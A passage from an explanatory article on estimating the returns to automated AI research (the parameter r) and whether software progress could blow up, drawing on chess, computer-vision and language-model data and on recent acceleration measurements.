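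A growing stock of chips also bends the line. 1/g can fall for years even though r is below 1, as in the earlier case where software sped up from 6 doublings a year to 8 with r at 0.9. Under the growth-rate law for that case, plotting the proportional change in g per month against g instead gives a straight line with slope s. The line crosses the vertical axis at p × gC, the contribution of new chips. This chart needs more accurate data because it depends on changes in g, which is itself a rate of change.

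### How little early data can settle

The next table shows three projects with p = 1, fixed chips and an initial doubling time of one month. The current doubling time, in days, is in brackets.

| Time since the start | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.95 times the start (33 days) | 2 times (30 days) | 2.05 times (29 days) |
| 3 months | 6.5 times (37 days) | 8 times (30 days) | 10 times (25 days) |
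| 6 months | 30 times (44 days) | 64 times (30 days) | 190 times (19 days) |
| 12 months | 360 times (59 days) | 4,100 times (30 days) | 5.5 million times (7 days) |

The three kinds of growth are easy to tell apart after a year. After three months, however, a 10% error in the initial doubling time would hide the difference, because steady growth with a doubling time of 27 days instead of 30 also gives a tenfold improvement.

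Telling the three kinds of growth apart requires detecting a change in the growth rate, and small errors in measuring S make that difficult. Suppose a company measures S once a month with a typical error of 10%. In the project with r = 1.1, the upward bend in the logarithm of S is only about half its standard error after three months. After six months it is about three times its standard error, but by then software is already almost 200 times better than at the start.

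Real measurements are much less accurate than that. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard halves every 9 months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. Ord warns that if the values are anywhere near the borderline, measurements this rough can't show which kind of growth will follow.

### Estimates from the record of human research

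No such series exists yet for fully automated research, so researchers have estimated r from years when people did the research. The most detailed data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of its playing strength between 2013 and 2024, and converted each gain into the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement. They measured research effort by the number of tests that volunteers' computers ran each day on proposed changes to the program.

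They fitted the law for the production of ideas to both series, with random noise that allows for sudden jumps, such as Stockfish's in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network. The best fit has p = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83 (standard error 0.15). If the error in r follows a bell curve, the chance that r exceeds 1 is about 12%.

A simpler way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. For Stockfish that gives 0.55/0.23, or 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. This method works only once software growth has settled at r times the growth rate of effort. With p at 0.39 and effort growing by 23% a year, the gap between 1/g and its settled value takes nearly eight years to halve. The data cover only eleven years, so Stockfish was probably still improving faster than its long-run rate.

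For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress for 2012 to 2022, which they compared with the number of people publishing in the field. They started with a very wide 90% interval for r, from 0.03 to 37. Updating on that single data point gave a median of 1.44 and a 90% interval from 0.82 to 2.42. The percentiles they report imply about an 87% chance that r exceeds 1.

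That median is almost the same as the simple ratio, 1.45, so it depends on the shortcut that failed for chess. The shortcut should work better here, because the number of authors grew about 64% a year in logarithmic terms, and growth settles sooner when effort rises quickly. Still, Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess estimate because the chess data are better.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, repeated the exercise for computer vision and reinforcement learning and added language models. The table below lists the main estimates. The last column is calculated from the published intervals, assuming a bell curve on a logarithmic scale where no finer percentiles are available.

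| Field | Source | Central estimate of r | 90% interval | Chance that r exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 | 12% |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 55% |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 87% |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 78% |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | Erdil and colleagues | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | over 95% |
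| Reinforcement learning | Ho and Whitfill | about 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 | about 60% |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 75% |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 97% |

Most of these chances are above one half, and other forecasts build on them. Forethought's median of 1.2, for example, starts from the computer-vision data. But the percentages account only for statistical error. They depend on three doubtful assumptions: that the equation is right, that the chosen series measures research effort, and that nothing else contributed to progress.

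Counting papers or authors misses ideas from neighbouring fields. Ho and Whitfill point out that language models use "residual connections", a technique inspired by work on computer vision. Counting only the leading companies would miss academic research, which has probably grown more slowly. Including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r.

### Computing power and staff that grew together

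The historical data come from years in which companies added both researchers and chips, while the feedback equation concerns a fixed stock of chips. Ho and Whitfill show how much this difference could matter, using OpenAI's growth from late 2022. In logarithmic terms, its spending on computing power grew at about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85. Computing power made up roughly two thirds of research spending, so they give it a weight of two thirds in research effort, which then grew at about 1.15 a year. Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency, about 1.1 a year, by that of research effort gives r = 0.96 when staff and computing power rise together.

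If chips are fixed, only the labour part can grow. In a model where each input has a constant percentage effect, r then falls to a third of its estimated value, so 0.96 becomes 0.32, and even the estimate of 1.89 for language models becomes 0.63. The interval for language models then lies almost entirely below 1, with an upper end of 1.07.

This correction is probably the strongest reason to doubt the high estimates, but its size is uncertain. The weight of two thirds assumes that companies pay for each input according to what it contributes. The correction also assumes that better software doesn't let useful experiments need less compute.

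More data of the same kind wouldn't separate the effects of the inputs. When two series both grow at nearly constant rates, each predicts the other, so a statistical fit can't tell their effects apart. Erdil and colleagues ran into this problem in data on American productivity, where the correlation between productivity and the number of researchers is 0.974. As a result, sixty-six years of data contain about as much information on p and β separately as three independent observations would. The ratio r is easier to estimate than p or β, but only if the researchers caused the progress, which the productivity data alone don't establish.

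### Two ratios from 2026

Tadepalli's returns to efficiency and to capability can each be measured by dividing a growth rate by the growth rate of research labour at the leading companies. He estimates that this labour grows at a rate of 0.86 a year, or about 2.4-fold each year.

The efficiency ratio divides the growth in research work per chip on tasks AI can already do by the growth in research labour. His central value of 1.07 comes from 0.92/0.86, and the ratio exceeds 1 in 56% of his simulations. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates, with half the weight on the cost of running models. Using each of the four alone gives very different answers:

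| What the estimate measures | Growth rate of efficiency, per year | Efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Computing power to train language models to a fixed standard | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Computing power to train image classifiers to a fixed standard | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training improvements that help at any scale | 0.09 | 0.10 |

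The last row leaves out improvements that help mainly in large training runs, which a loop on fixed chips might not be able to rely on. The ratio also depends on what counts as research input in the denominator. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew only about 23% a year, and using that figure would raise the ratio to 4.4. Counting computing power for experiments as an input would lower it to 0.8.

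To estimate the capability ratio, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and estimates from the spread of task lengths that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. He also has to assume how far automated tasks can substitute for tasks that aren't automated. The resulting ratio is 3.45 in the central case and exceeds 1 in 85% of simulations.

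Both ratios exceed 1 in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli stresses that this is a share of draws from ranges he chose, not the probability that an explosion will happen. The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure next, which is the rate of efficiency growth. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth are explosive, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the variance in the outcome, whereas knowing the other five inputs would remove 24%.

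### Local estimates and distant outcomes

Even an exact value of r applies only to the levels measured. Ord shows that, without a strong assumption about the form of the equation, no measurement over a limited range can confirm or exclude a blow-up. In the series with 10%, 20% and 30% monthly growth, s is above zero at every measurement but falls from 0.1 at month 10 to 0.025 at month 20, and there is no blow-up.

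Ord still counts an s above zero as some evidence for an explosion and an s below zero as some evidence against one. He recommends also looking at whether the exponent is rising or falling, and at how quickly and how far companies can shorten the generation time. Estimates from human research have to be extrapolated especially far. Ho and Whitfill note that economists developed the equation for inputs that grow by a few percent a year, while automation could multiply research labour by several factors of ten within a few years.

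### What the choice of scale changes

The logarithm of an exponential is a straight line, so the same progress can look steady on one scale and slow on another. In Ord's example, chess programs have gained Elo points, the usual measure of playing strength, at a roughly constant rate. But Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so those odds have grown exponentially. In Erdil and colleagues' conversion, 99 Elo points equal one doubling of Stockfish's efficiency, and efficiency growth of 55% a year appears as a steady 79 points a year.

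Using the wrong scale for the software level can give the wrong answer on the 1/g chart. If S grows exponentially but someone calculates g from the logarithm of S instead of S itself, 1/g rises by one month every month. With p = 1, that slope implies r = 0.5, when the true value is 1.

Raising S to a power is less harmful. If a benchmark is proportional to S², its growth rate is always twice that of S, so 1/g is half as large and its slope is half as steep. The line still slopes the same way and meets zero on the same date.

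Estimates that divide one growth rate by another don't have this protection. Most published estimates of r are for training efficiency, while the threshold of 1 applies to S, the amount of research labour that the chips supply. If S doubles twice each time training efficiency doubles, as Forethought assumes, an r of 0.8 measured on training efficiency corresponds to 1.6 for S. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows how training efficiency translates into an effective number of researchers, or whether the efficiency of running models has the same returns. This uncertainty alone could move several estimates across the threshold.

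Ord proves that whether growth blows up depends much less on the choice of scale than whether it accelerates. If S becomes infinite at a certain date, so does its logarithm, because the logarithm also passes every finite level as S grows. The same holds for any two measures that are "similar" in Ord's sense, meaning that if one grows without bound then so does the other. Similar measures can still differ in whether their growth is faster than exponential.

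This is reassuring in theory but helps little with early data. If S follows a hyperbola that starts at S = 1, a plot of 1/g for the logarithm of S rises for the first 63% of the time to the blow-up, as if growth were slowing, and only then falls towards zero.

### Task lengths that can become infinite

The time horizon, like the mean time between failures, can become infinite while other measures stay finite. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of a task, and developers reduce that rate by one percentage point a month. Its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is about 7 hours at first, 14 hours after five months, 69 hours after nine, and infinite after ten, when the failure rate reaches zero.

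The 1/g chart for this series is a perfectly straight falling line, like that of a hyperbola with s = 1. But in this example only the failure rate changes, falling steadily to zero, and that can happen without a faster AI or a feedback loop.

Ord warns that an infinite time horizon would mean only that an AI could reliably do the kinds of task in the benchmark, however long they were. The AI might still be poor at learning from few examples, continuing to learn on the job or doing original work, and another system might do the same tasks with far less computing power. He also doubts that progress on such a measure would shorten the generation time much, because the time horizon measures how long an AI can work, not how fast.

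### Is progress speeding up now?

AI progress has accelerated on several measures. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast in the most recent two years as in the two years before. The best-fitting break is a 90% speed-up in April 2024. The report also finds a 40% speed-up in the time horizon, starting in October 2024. Chan and colleagues estimate a larger change in the time horizon, from doubling every seven months to doubling about every three months since 2024.

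Multiplying efficiency by a fixed factor adds a fixed number of points to the index, so points per year are proportional to a growth rate and suit the 1/g chart well. A straight line through 1/g for the two periods would reach zero, meaning infinitely fast growth, little more than a year after the end of the data. But a single step to a new steady rate fits the two points just as well. Epoch AI links the timing of the change to the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, which could have caused such a step.

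Anthropic's figures for its own models show a larger and more recent jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic fitted its version of the index with breaks at different models. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With a break at Claude Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The two estimates differ because of Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model that scored about eight points more than Opus 4.6 had two months earlier.

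A single model, Mythos Preview, is weak evidence of a trend. It may be larger than the Opus models, in which case much of the jump came from computing power and later models could return to a slower pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic might also have tuned its models more closely to its internal benchmarks. Either possibility would make 4.28 too high an estimate of how much software progress has sped up.

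Benchmarks also have upper limits. METR found that Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, near the most that METR's tests could measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies.

Evidence from inside AI companies is harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that the productivity gain from AI would have to be about ten times as large to double overall progress. Staff estimated a fourfold gain, so doubling progress would take a gain of roughly fortyfold. Redwood disagrees and guesses that making researchers work about five times as fast would be enough. If progress is a power of labour, Anthropic's figure implies an exponent of 0.19 and Redwood's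 implies 0.43. These are rough lower guides to p, because overall progress also includes gains from new chips. For the same r and starting speed, the time to a blow-up would be more than twice as long with Anthropic's exponent as with Redwood's.

None of this evidence determines r. While people still do much of the research and companies keep buying chips, a 90% increase in the growth rate of research effort eventually produces a 90% increase in software growth, whether r is 0.5 or 2. A new training method can also speed up software growth without any change in effort. The acceleration since 2024 shows that the pace of AI progress isn't fixed, but it is consistent both with the early stage of an explosion and with companies having spent more and found a better method.

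To estimate r, researchers would have to compare the change in software progress with separate changes in labour and in computing power. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies report how they divide research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill prefer experiments, such as giving randomly chosen researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much they improve an algorithm. Assigning budgets at random would remove the correlation between staff and computing power that spoils the historical data. But these experiments would not show whether the improvements still work in the largest training runs, which only a few companies can afford.
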